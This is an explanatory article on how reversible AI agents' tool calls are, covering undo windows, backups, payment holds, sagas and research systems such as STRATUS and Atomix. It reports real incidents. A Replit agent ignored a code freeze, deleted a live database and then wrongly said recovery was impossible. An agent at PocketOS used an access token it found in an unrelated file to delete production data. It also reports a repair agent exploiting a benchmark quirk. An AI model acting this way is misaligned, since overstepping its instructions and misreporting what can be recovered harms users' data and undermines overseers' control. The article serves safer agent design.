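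Undo windows range from seconds to months. Gmail gives the sender five seconds by default to click "Undo", according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists the other settings as 10, 20 and 30 seconds. After that, the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

Databases have longer windows, but their length depends on the customer's settings and plan. Replit keeps a continuous history of each live database, and an authorised user can restore the database to any second within the past seven days. A customer can shorten this window to six hours, turn it off or, on the more expensive plans, extend it to 28 days. Extending a window doesn't bring back history that has already expired. Moving to the cheaper Core plan cuts a longer window back to seven days, so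 a deletion could become permanent up to three weeks sooner.

With some backups, recovery can lose more work the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, so a single number doesn't describe the window. Railway offers daily backups that last 6 days, weekly ones that last a month and monthly ones that last three months. A company that uses all three can go back to within a day of a recent mistake. If it finds the mistake after ten days, the last good copy can be up to a week older than the mistake, and after two months it can be up to a month older. Recovery is still possible in both cases, but the company loses the work it did between the copy and the mistake.

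Restoring data can be hard to undo. Replit users can go back to an earlier time and then to an even earlier one, but not forward again, so someone who picks the wrong time may lose good data. When a Railway customer restores a volume backup, Railway removes any newer backups.

The way to undo a card payment changes once the money has moved. A business can first authorise a payment, which places a hold on the customer's money, and capture the money later. It can cancel the hold at no cost until it captures the money, but after that it has to issue a refund. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that Stripe, which processes the payment, doesn't return its original fees on a refund. Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* adds that cancelling a hold avoids "back-and-forth accounting entries". Under the categories used for agents' tools, cancelling a hold is close to exact restoration, while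 a refund is compensation.

According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a hold on an online payment that the customer started lasts seven days for the four main American card brands. If the business started the payment, a Visa hold lasts only 4 days and 18 hours. For in-person payments, the three brands other than Visa allow two days. Some payment methods, such as the Dutch system iDEAL, don't support holds at all. A tool called `charge_customer` could therefore have an undo window of a week, two days or nothing, depending on how the customer pays.

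A hold also differs from a deleted file in that its expiry undoes the action. If nobody acts on a mistaken hold, the customer gets the money back when it expires, whereas a mistakenly deleted file is permanently lost when the trash folder's period expires.

The office agent's `refund_payment` also has a cancellation window. Stripe doesn't publish its length, and *Canceling a refund* describes it only as "very short". Some refunds issued soon after the original charge go through as reversals, which remove that charge from the customer's statement instead of adding a separate credit. A business can't cancel a reversal, even though it leaves less residue than other refunds.

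### The time it takes to notice

An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Let *T* be the length of the window and *m* the average time it takes to notice a mistake. If the times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that an unnoticed mistake is equally likely to come to light on any given day however old it is, the share that someone notices in time is

1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)

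The table applies this to four windows. It is an illustration with assumed averages, since nobody has measured *m* for an office agent.

| Window | Average of 1 hour to notice | Average of 1 day | Average of 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 in 360 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 86,000 |
| 48 hours | nearly all | 86% | 18% |
| 7 days | nearly all | 99.9% | 50% |
| 30 days | nearly all | nearly all | 95% |

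When people notice a mistake only because they need the missing file, ten days is a plausible average time for them to notice it. At that rate, they would notice about 95% of mistakes while the file is still in a 30-day trash folder, but only 18% within a 48-hour delay. A ten-second delay on email helps almost only with slips that the sender sees while clicking, and there may be no one watching when an agent sends an email.

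This formula depends only on the ratio of *T* to *m*, so halving the average time it takes to notice mistakes catches as many of them as doubling the window. To catch 95% of mistakes, the window has to be about three times that average. For a 48-hour window, that means noticing mistakes within 16 hours on average. A daily review of what the agent deleted might achieve this with fewer resources than a longer window would need, if the reviewer actually checks the deletions.

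Real mistakes probably don't follow this distribution. Some are obvious at once, while others stay hidden until the end of the quarter. Suppose people notice half of the mistakes after an hour on average and the other half after 20 days. The overall average is still about ten days, but a 48-hour window now catches 55% of mistakes instead of 18%, because it catches nearly all the obvious ones. A 30-day window catches 89% instead of 95%, because some of the hidden ones take longer than that to notice.

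The undo window also has to cover the time it takes to respond. If an agent deletes something at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Someone who notices on Saturday may still be unable to reach a colleague with the right password. A label that gives the window's length would be more useful than one that just says "reversible", but whether 48 hours is enough depends on the company's working habits, which the tool's developer doesn't know.

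### What readers and payees keep

A disclosure can be undone only until someone reads the information, and the sender often can't tell when that happens. If Priya had been at lunch for the hour in which she belonged to the finance group, removing her would have undone the call completely. Likewise, deleting a message from a recipient's inbox helps only if the recipient hasn't read it. A recipient who promises to delete an attachment may have forwarded it already, and the sender has no way to check.

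Sometimes the company can make the disclosed information useless. If the agent posts a database password in a public channel, the company can change the password so that anyone who copied the old one can't use it again. Replit advises users to do this after exposing the connection details of a live database. This works only for information the company is free to change, and only if nobody has used it first. The company can't change what it paid people last year, so the salary list stays useful to whoever has it. Both calls might go through the same `send_message` tool with different text.

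Similarly, a payee can spend money before the payer notices a mistake. Suppose the office agent refunds €600 to the wrong customer, who uses it to pay the rent. Charging the customer €600 two weeks later balances the company's books but may push the customer's account into overdraft. A supplier that is paid early may spend the money on stock it wouldn't otherwise have bought. Taking the money back doesn't undo what the payee did with it, and the payer may never find out.

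Payment tools can also disclose information. Stripe emails the customer about each refund if the business has switched on refund emails and has the customer's details on file. The business may then cancel a mistaken refund in time but still have to explain to the customer why no money arrived. The customer may also have seen a hold that was later voided, since Stripe notes that some card statements don't clearly distinguish holds from completed payments. In both cases, the company's bank balance ends up unchanged, but the customer may already have seen the transaction.

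### Who is able to undo

Whether a call can be undone can depend on who is trying to undo it. A user who removes a live database from a Replit app can't restore it themselves. Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days, and after that nobody can. If the principal is the user, restoring the database requires someone else's help from the start.

Stripe lets a business cancel a card refund only in the Dashboard, the website its staff use, and not through the programming interface that an agent's tool would normally call. The agent can therefore issue a refund but can't cancel it, though a bookkeeper may be able to if the agent alerts them quickly enough.

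Giving an agent every power to restore data is risky. Restoring usually overwrites live data, which is why Replit allows only people who can already edit a database to restore it. An agent that can manage backups may also be able to delete them, so it could mistakenly destroy both the data and the backup. A backup that only an administrator can reach takes longer to use but is much safer from the agent.

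Waghmare and Sufi's definition of restoration excludes a provider's help, even when that help eventually brings the data back. This is the better standard for a label that a gate relies on, because a customer can't count on a recovery that the provider never promised, and may have to wait days to find out whether it is possible. The provider's help does count when assessing how much damage a mistake finally did.

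Providers depend on other companies too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund worth $124 billion that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with another company. Google had copied the data across regions, which protected against the failure of a data centre but not against this deletion, because the same mistake could reach all of those copies.

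### The Replit deletion, July 2025

In two well-documented incidents, an agent deleted a company's live database. A person noticed almost immediately each time, so the main difficulty was finding out what could still be restored and by whom, not the length of the undo window.

The first happened to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, while he was building an app with Replit's agent. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran a command against the live database and destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

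Lemkin then asked about recovery. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts of 18 July, in which Lemkin says the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. All of this was wrong. Lemkin tried the feature and reported the same day that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) says that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which probably means only that Lemkin started the rollback without the agent's help.

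*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had already described the feature two months earlier for Neon, the company that stored Replit's databases. Every checkpoint covered the app's data as well as its code, and Neon typically kept the history for up to seven days. Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, also listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback would reverse. The user had a saved prior state, the authority to restore it, and plenty of time to do so.

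Missing information is a simpler explanation for the agent's false answer than deception, which SaaStr alleges. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents. A language model that lacks the facts about a feature can easily give a confident false answer, and this one had nothing to gain from the data staying lost. Whatever the cause, SaaStr says the answer nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it for more than a week, the history would probably have expired, making the answer true.

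This agent treated a reversible action as permanent, the opposite of the mistake people usually worry about. A user who believed it and gave up would have lost data that could still be restored. An agent is guessing about what can be undone unless it has checked the system, so a user who is told that data is gone should ask the provider or try the restore feature.

Masad quickly announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, make the agent search Replit's documentation, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Today the agent can't modify the live database directly. But if it changes the structure of the test database, such as by removing a column, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user publishes the app and approves the change.

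Replit has also changed what a rollback does. Rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the test database but not the live one, which users have to restore separately. The agent's statement that rollback didn't cover the live database was false in July 2025 but would be true now. Anyone who had labeled the agent's database tool from the 2025 documentation would have had to revise the label.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

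PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. When some credentials didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway.

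To do this, the agent needed an access token, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it also allowed every other operation in the account. The agent used it to call `volumeDelete`, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused the call, but this one is consistent with the task the agent was working on.

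Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane concluded that PocketOS's backups had been deleted along with its data. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Crane contacted Railway's leaders publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old copy so that its customers could work, but the restored database didn't match Stripe's records. Businesses that had signed up in the past three months were still paying through Stripe but had no accounts in the database. The payment records ran to April and the database only to January,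 with no recovery line between them.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes after Cooper took it up with Crane. Getting to that point had taken about two days, so the technical work was evidently a small part of the delay. By then, most of the harm to the rental companies had already happened.

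Railway had backups that its customers couldn't see. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that it keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of events such as hardware failure. He also says that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so it may have hidden them without destroying them. Railway doesn't specify which kind of backup it restored from, but Crane couldn't have used either without Railway's help.

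According to the same account, a deletion through the API ran immediately "with no way to undo it", but Railway had undone this one. Both statements are correct because the customer had no way to undo the deletion, while Railway, the provider, did.

Railway delayed volume deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to cancel them. The agent instead used a function that Cooper described as a legacy endpoint without this delay. The same operation on the same volume therefore had an undo window of two days by one route and none by the other, so a single reversibility label on "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of them.

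A Railway employee had explained the difference to another customer less than two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume on 13 April with the same function while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, but didn't mention disaster backups. The answer was accurate about what customers could do, but PocketOS's recovery shows that Railway itself could sometimes restore deleted data.

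Railway changed the function within days so that deletions through the programming interface also wait 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so each one is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single project or environment already existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Neither describes a token that could only change web addresses, which is what Crane wanted.

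The 48-hour delay doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's contents. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) replaced a database's volume, then posted *Production Data Loss* on Railway's help forum, asking for the database back. The reply explained that deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period, but wiping it doesn't. Railway's guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. It advises customers to export their own copies, since only those are sure to survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project. On 20 May, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway itself offline, which gave customers another reason to follow that advice.

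## Sequences of calls

Suppose the office agent is clearing space on the shared drive and finds a folder of signed contracts and a backup of that folder. If it deletes only one of them, someone can restore it from the other, but if it deletes both, the contracts are gone. Agents usually make many calls in a row, so a label is of limited use unless it also gives some information about the whole sequence.

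### Data and its backup

In the table, 1 means that a folder exists and 0 that it doesn't.

| Contracts, backup | Call | Result | Can someone undo the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Delete the contracts | 0, 1 | Yes, from the backup |
| 1, 1 | Delete the backup | 1, 0 | Yes, from the contracts |
| 0, 1 | Delete the backup | 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | Delete the contracts | 0, 0 | No |

Each call appears twice, once as reversible and once as irreversible. A developer who tried the two deletions separately on a healthy drive would find both reversible and might label the tool reversible.

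No rule for combining labels could fix this. Suppose the agent deletes two unrelated drafts, each with its own backup. Both calls are labelled "reversible", and someone can undo the pair. Deleting the contracts and their backup also takes two calls labelled "reversible", but nobody can undo that pair. A rule that uses only the labels gives the same answer for both pairs, so it must be wrong about one. Using the worst-case label, "no remedy", avoids the mistake by sending every deletion to a person.

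A label tied to the state is correct if the gate computes it at the right moment. If the agent proposes both deletions together and the gate checks each against the current drive, both pass, because both folders still exist. The gate that Kang and colleagues built can make this mistake because it checks proposed calls against the current state without simulating their effects, and it scores an undo sequence by its weakest step. Two deletions that each score 1 would also score 1 as a pair, unless the gate's separate check for overlapping steps caught the conflict. A safer gate checks each call just before it runs, so its label for the second deletion takes the first into account. Even that would not have been enough at PocketOS, where one call cut the customer off from both the data and its backups.

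### Undoing calls in reverse order

Labels tied to the state do combine. Let *a*₁ take the state from *s*₀ to *s*₁, and let *a*₂ take it from *s*₁ to *s*₂. If each call is reversible in the state where it runs, there is an undo sequence π₂ that leads from *s*₂ to *s*₁ and another, π₁, that leads from *s*₁ to *s*₀. Running them in reverse order restores the start:

*s*₀ → *a*₁ → *s*₁ → *a*₂ → *s*₂ → π₂ → *s*₁ → π₁ → *s*₀

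The same argument works for any number of calls, since each undo leaves the state that the next one needs. The order of the undos matters because one can affect the result of another call. If an agent creates a folder and then moves a file into it, deleting the folder first would also delete the file.

In the planning model, the converse also holds. If some sequence leads from the final state back to *s*₀, then every call along the way was reversible. From the state after any call, the agent could run the remaining calls, return to *s*₀ and repeat the earlier calls to reach the state before that call. So one irreversible call makes the whole sequence irreversible, whatever calls follow.

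The guarantee has conditions that often aren't met in an office. It assumes that nobody else has acted before the undo begins, and it covers only undoing all the calls, not reversing the first and keeping the second.

Compensation doesn't combine so neatly, because each compensation leaves a residue that affects the next. Suppose the agent has €50 left in a prepaid account and makes two bookings, with cancellation fees of €40 and €20. It can afford to cancel either booking but not both. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step misses this accumulation, since five refunds that each score 0.9 because of a small fee still score 0.9 together.

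Small chances of failure accumulate too. If each undo works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all twenty undos in a sequence will succeed only about 82% of the time.

### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

Some tasks need a step that nobody can undo, which raises the question of where in the sequence to put it. Researchers worked on this around 1990 for multidatabase systems, in which one transaction runs across several databases with separate owners. Each database commits its own part independently, much as an agent's tools do. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed a model in which one transaction could include both steps that have a compensation and steps that don't. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) allowed steps to be either compensatable or retriable. A retriable step may fail at first but will eventually succeed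 if the system keeps trying. The same line of research named the pivot, a step that may fail permanently and that has no compensation once it succeeds.

Two questions therefore decide where a step belongs:

| | Will succeed if repeated | May fail for good |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a compensation** | Anywhere | Before the pivot |
| **Has no compensation** | After the pivot | It is the pivot |

The compensatable steps must run first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If any step up to and including the pivot fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, as in a saga. Once the pivot succeeds, the system can't go back, but it doesn't need to, because every remaining step will eventually succeed.

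A sequence with two pivots has no such guarantee, because if the first succeeds and the second fails, the system can neither finish nor go back.

Labels such as "irreversible" cover only one of the two questions. Emailing an itinerary and buying a non-refundable ticket are both irreversible, but the email should go last because it is very unlikely to fail permanently, while the ticket may sell out. MCP has no hint for this difference either, since `idempotentHint` doesn't indicate whether a repeated call will eventually succeed.

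Whether a step is retriable also depends on the state. Booking a room at one hotel is retriable only while that hotel has rooms. Booking a room somewhere in the city is much closer to retriable. More than one system can often do the same job, and Elmagarmid and colleagues used this flexibility.

### Booking a trip

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) illustrates its agent system with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. The system makes five bookings in order: the flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. Every step is in effect compensatable, because each booking has a cancellation as its compensation, with whatever fee the airline, hotel or railway charges.

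Cheap flights often aren't. Suppose the hotels allow free cancellation, the train ticket is refundable, and the airline sells both flights on one non-refundable ticket. The rule then gives a different order:

1. Reserve the Berlin hotel (compensatable).
2. Reserve the Cologne hotel (compensatable).
3. Buy the train ticket (compensatable).
4. Buy the flights (pivot).
5. Email the itinerary to the traveller (retriable).

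If the Cologne hotel is full, the agent cancels the Berlin one and plans again. If the fare has risen above the budget by step 4, the agent cancels the train and both hotels. Buying the flights first could leave the traveller with a ticket to a city with no rooms available.

The hotel dates depend on the flights, but the agent doesn't have to buy the flights first. It can settle the dates by searching for flights, which changes nothing, and buy the tickets later. If the fare rises in the meantime, the traveller loses only reservations that the agent can cancel.

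Two separate non-refundable tickets would be two pivots. One solution is to buy a refundable outbound ticket, which makes that step compensatable. If the non-refundable ticket costs $600 and the refundable one $650, the extra $50 is worth paying when the return flight has more than a 1 in 13 chance of falling through.

The natural time to ask for approval is just before step 4, when the traveller can see the actual reservations and prices, and refusing only means cancelling a few bookings. Before step 1 the prices may still change, and after step 4 it is too late to refuse. The request should also show the email in step 5, because the agent will send it as soon as the purchase goes through. The agent shouldn't wait too long for an answer, because if free cancellation ends after two days and the traveller refuses after three, the traveller will have to pay to cancel.

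Chang and Geng put approval earlier, before the first booking. The user approves the itinerary, and if a booking fails, the system compensates, makes a new plan and asks again. This treats hotel bookings more cautiously, but the user may have to approve several plans because of reservations that the agent could have cancelled without asking.

### Keeping track of completed steps

To compensate in the right order, a system has to track which steps it has completed. SagaLLM stores this information outside the language model rather than relying on the model to recall it. It keeps the bookings, a log of each operation's inputs, outputs and reasons, and a graph of which operations depend on which. If a flight falls through, the software uses the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on it.

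Chang and Geng tested four models in March 2025 on planning problems with sudden changes. In one, friends are driving to a wedding when, at 1:00 p.m., an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leaving for the airport just after 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that makes this kind of mistake about its own past actions could cancel a booking it never made or forget one it had made. In another problem, a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner. Claude 3.7's new schedule left a turkey unattended in the oven, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner past its deadline.

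These are good reasons to keep a log outside the model, but they are little evidence of how well compensation works. The tests involved only schedules, so no system booked or cancelled anything, and the paper describes individual plans instead of giving success rates. Chang and Geng also write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet OpenAI's o1 produced a plan, which they call feasible but coarse, that got everyone to the wedding by 2:40 for photographs at 3:00. All four models are old, and newer ones may well keep better track of events.

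### Trying a repair and rolling it back

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that depends on undoing calls in reverse order. The system is a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses repairs that don't help.

The repair agent may use only commands that can be undone. The system rejects destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. During the repair, the system saves the earlier state of each changed object on a stack, and the undo agent restores these states starting with the most recent. Only one agent may make changes at a time.

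After at most 20 commands, the system compares how serious the failure was before and after the repair. Its severity score is

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights are positive. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses all of it. In one example, installing a faulty version of a program raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. In another, moving work off a failing machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the repair stands.

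Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the score, measured between repair attempts, never rises above its level when the failure began. A repair is kept only if it hasn't raised the score, and otherwise the undo agent restores the old state. But the proof assumes that undo is exact, that no other agent is making changes, and that no one sees what happens during a failed attempt. Customers who used the service while the score was 30 would have noticed. The score also omits lost data, so a repair that removed a backup wouldn't change it.

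The experiments give unusually direct evidence that undo is useful. On 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS used the GPT-4o model and was tested with parts of its method removed:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Try only one repair | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |

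Retrying without undo solved just one more problem than not retrying, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The sample is only 13 problems, but the full version's lead over both is large. The full version took about 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for AIOpsLab's own agent, which solved 6 of the 13.

A second benchmark, ITBench, is less informative. STRATUS solved 9 of its 18 problems, but in eight of the benchmark's problems it exploited the fact that restarting a failed component made the simulated fault disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults. There is also little evidence from live services for this kind of agent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud software research, found four such systems in production, but every report came from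 the company or operator that had built the agent.

### Holding effects back

STRATUS can refuse commands it can't undo, but an office agent that refused to send email would be of little use. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles such calls by changing when they take effect. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies what the tool reads or changes and assigns its effect to a class.

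| Class | When the agent calls the tool | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | The call runs at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | The change waits | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | The call waits | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

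When an agent books a holiday, Atomix books the flight, hotel and car immediately but holds the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. Gray proposed the same delay for cash machines in 1981. While the email is held, the agent receives a message that the email is queued, so the method suits calls whose results the agent doesn't need for its next step.

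Atomix also addresses the condition that nobody else has acted. Before a task's changes become final, Atomix closes the list of everything the task has read or changed and waits for earlier tasks that use the same things. If something the task read has since changed, Atomix abandons the task.

Suppose two agents are clearing space at the same time. One sees that the contracts have a backup and deletes the contracts, while the other sees the contracts and deletes the backup. Each check was correct when the agent made it, but together the agents destroy the data. Atomix should stop whichever task comes later, provided that its adapter delays deletions. If deletions run immediately, both copies may be gone before Atomix detects the conflict.

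Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar case in which four agents tried to cancel or change the same order. Without protection, the agents made an average of 4.97 conflicting changes per run. Locking the order only during each call only reduced the average to 4.91, because an agent could still base its decision on outdated information. With Atomix, the agents made no conflicting changes in 100 runs.

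In simulated customer service for a shop, where 30% of calls failed in some way, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks with nothing left over or repeated. Most of the other methods managed at most two. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying from there did about as well, with 16, so this test alone doesn't show that transactions are better. The difference appeared in a test with 500 emails that should never have gone out because their tasks had failed or been overtaken:

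| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. The saga did badly on invalid emails because its compensations run after an email has been sent. Atomix and two other methods sent no invalid emails, but the other two needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

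Atomix still depends on a static label, since the developer chooses the class in advance. The label works because the software enforces the delay that goes with it, but when the label was wrong, 60% of the invalid emails got through.

Delaying calls doesn't remove the problem of two pivots either. If a task holds two irreversible calls, Atomix releases them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has taken effect. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which calls took effect.

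### Restoring the agent but not the world

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of an agent's conversation and memory so that a user can rewind the agent after a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's context but doesn't undo the emails it sent or the payments it made. The agent may then repeat these actions because they are no longer in its context.

Ordinary programs guard against repeated effects by attaching an identifier to each request, and the service ignores a second request with the same identifier. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, explain why this can fail for agents. A program sends an identical request after it restarts, while a language model writes the request again and may change the identifier, so the service treats it as new. In their tests with simulated services, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint repeated an effect, and none of the ten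 runs without a restore did. The experiment was small and used one model, but its results fit user reports, which include emails sent twice and repeated charges. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees that each effect happens only once.

The survey also includes a case in which Cursor users found that going back to one agent's checkpoint also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

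If an agent is restored to a moment just after a person approved something, it may also regain the approval without any record of having used it. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own record of which ones have been used. In the tests, a service that did this refused every attempt to reuse an approval.

Zheng and colleagues propose software that keeps a log of irreversible effects outside the agent. If the restored agent makes the same request again, the software returns the recorded answer without repeating the call. If the request differs in an important way, such as the amount or recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. A language model would judge whether two requests are the same, and it could be wrong. The researchers have not yet tested this design. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another system, Crab, which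 also returns recorded answers so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

A user who wants to undo an agent's actions and rewind its memory should undo the actions first. For example, the memory may hold the booking numbers needed to cancel a trip, and rewinding it would erase them.

### Calls that may or may not have happened

Suppose the office agent calls `refund_payment` and the connection times out. The payment processor may have issued the refund before the reply was lost, or it may never have received the request. Let *q* be the probability that the refund went through. Repeating the call has probability *q* of refunding the customer twice, and charging the customer to undo the refund has probability 1 − *q* of taking back money they never received. Neither is safe unless the agent first finds out whether the refund went through.

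Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested software that makes this check before retrying. After an unclear reply, the software looks up whether the intended result exists and gets back true, false or unknown. It repeats the call only if the answer is false. If the answer is unknown, it waits and checks again, because some systems take time to show a change.

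The agent did two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs of each method at each fault level. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them, and some of the rest completed only partly or showed their results late.

| At the highest fault level | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Customer task: runs with duplicate effects | 72% | 20% |
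| Invoice task: runs with duplicate effects | 76% | 20% |
| Customer task: success | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice task: success | 96% | 100% |

A run could apparently succeed and still contain a duplicate, because the formal test for the customer task checks the account's status and activation date but not how many welcome messages the customer received.

In a separate comparison on the customer task, checking without ever retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying. Checking alone succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while checking and then retrying succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The benefit therefore came from checking, and each retry added another chance of error. An agent would also be able to use the same check to find out whether there is anything to undo, although Mansoor and colleagues tested only retries. Even after checking,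 the agent can be wrong if the original request arrives later.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied lost replies on a larger scale, running each task twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with the reply to a successful call removed. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks normally. Of the tasks they could do, they completed only 46.7% correctly when a reply went missing, and simply retrying produced duplicates in 53% of trials. Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of cases and GLM-5.2 in 22%. Changing the tools made far more difference than changing the model. When every tool recognised repeated requests, Gemini and GLM recovered in 97% of cases with no duplicates.

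Calls that stop halfway are harder to handle because a saga relies on the database to clean up after a step that fails partway through, and many of an agent's tools have no such cleanup. On four tasks where a fault interrupted a call in the middle of its changes, simple retries and request identifiers recovered no cases. Checking first recovered 26% of cases, all from one task in which the agent could see that a new server was already running and continue. In another task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked Git, and the recovery method had no way to remove it.

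## Tests of reversibility labels on real tools

Anyone can test a reversibility label by making the call, trying to undo it and comparing the result with the starting state. Researchers have done this for only a handful of tools. More often they count how many tools have labels, or compare one set of labels with another. Those methods can reveal missing or inconsistent labels, but they can't show whether a label is true.

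### How many tools have labels

Many MCP servers supply no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that run on a user's own computer and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. Of the 195 that started, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none on any. Across these servers, 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no hints. In a small, hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so surveys of popular servers overstate how common labelling is. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (about 18%).

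Simple counts can also overstate how useful the hints are. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints on 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but 45% of the tools came from a single publisher that sets all four hints on every tool. Without that publisher, 52.8% had at least one. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8% of tools, but it is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only, which left 12.9%. Hints marked only 3.1% of all tools as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so these figures describe what servers declare, not what the tools do.

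In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code instead. They sampled 1,000 repositories from MCP's official registry and drew 366 tools that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive. Language models judged 269 of these to be destructive. After correcting for tools that the program had missed, Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor any confirmation step of their own. The 95% confidence interval is wide (43% to 88%), partly because the correction rests on only 40 repositories.

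A wrong hint is worse than a missing one, because a client should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. About 5.4% of the destructive tools that the program flagged had a hint declaring them read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step. Including the tools it missed raises the share to at least 10.6%. Some of these hints may be correct under MCP's definition, which classes sending a message as additive, whereas Yao and colleagues count it as destructive.

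### Five classes of recovery

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes labels about recovery rather than destruction and tests some of them.

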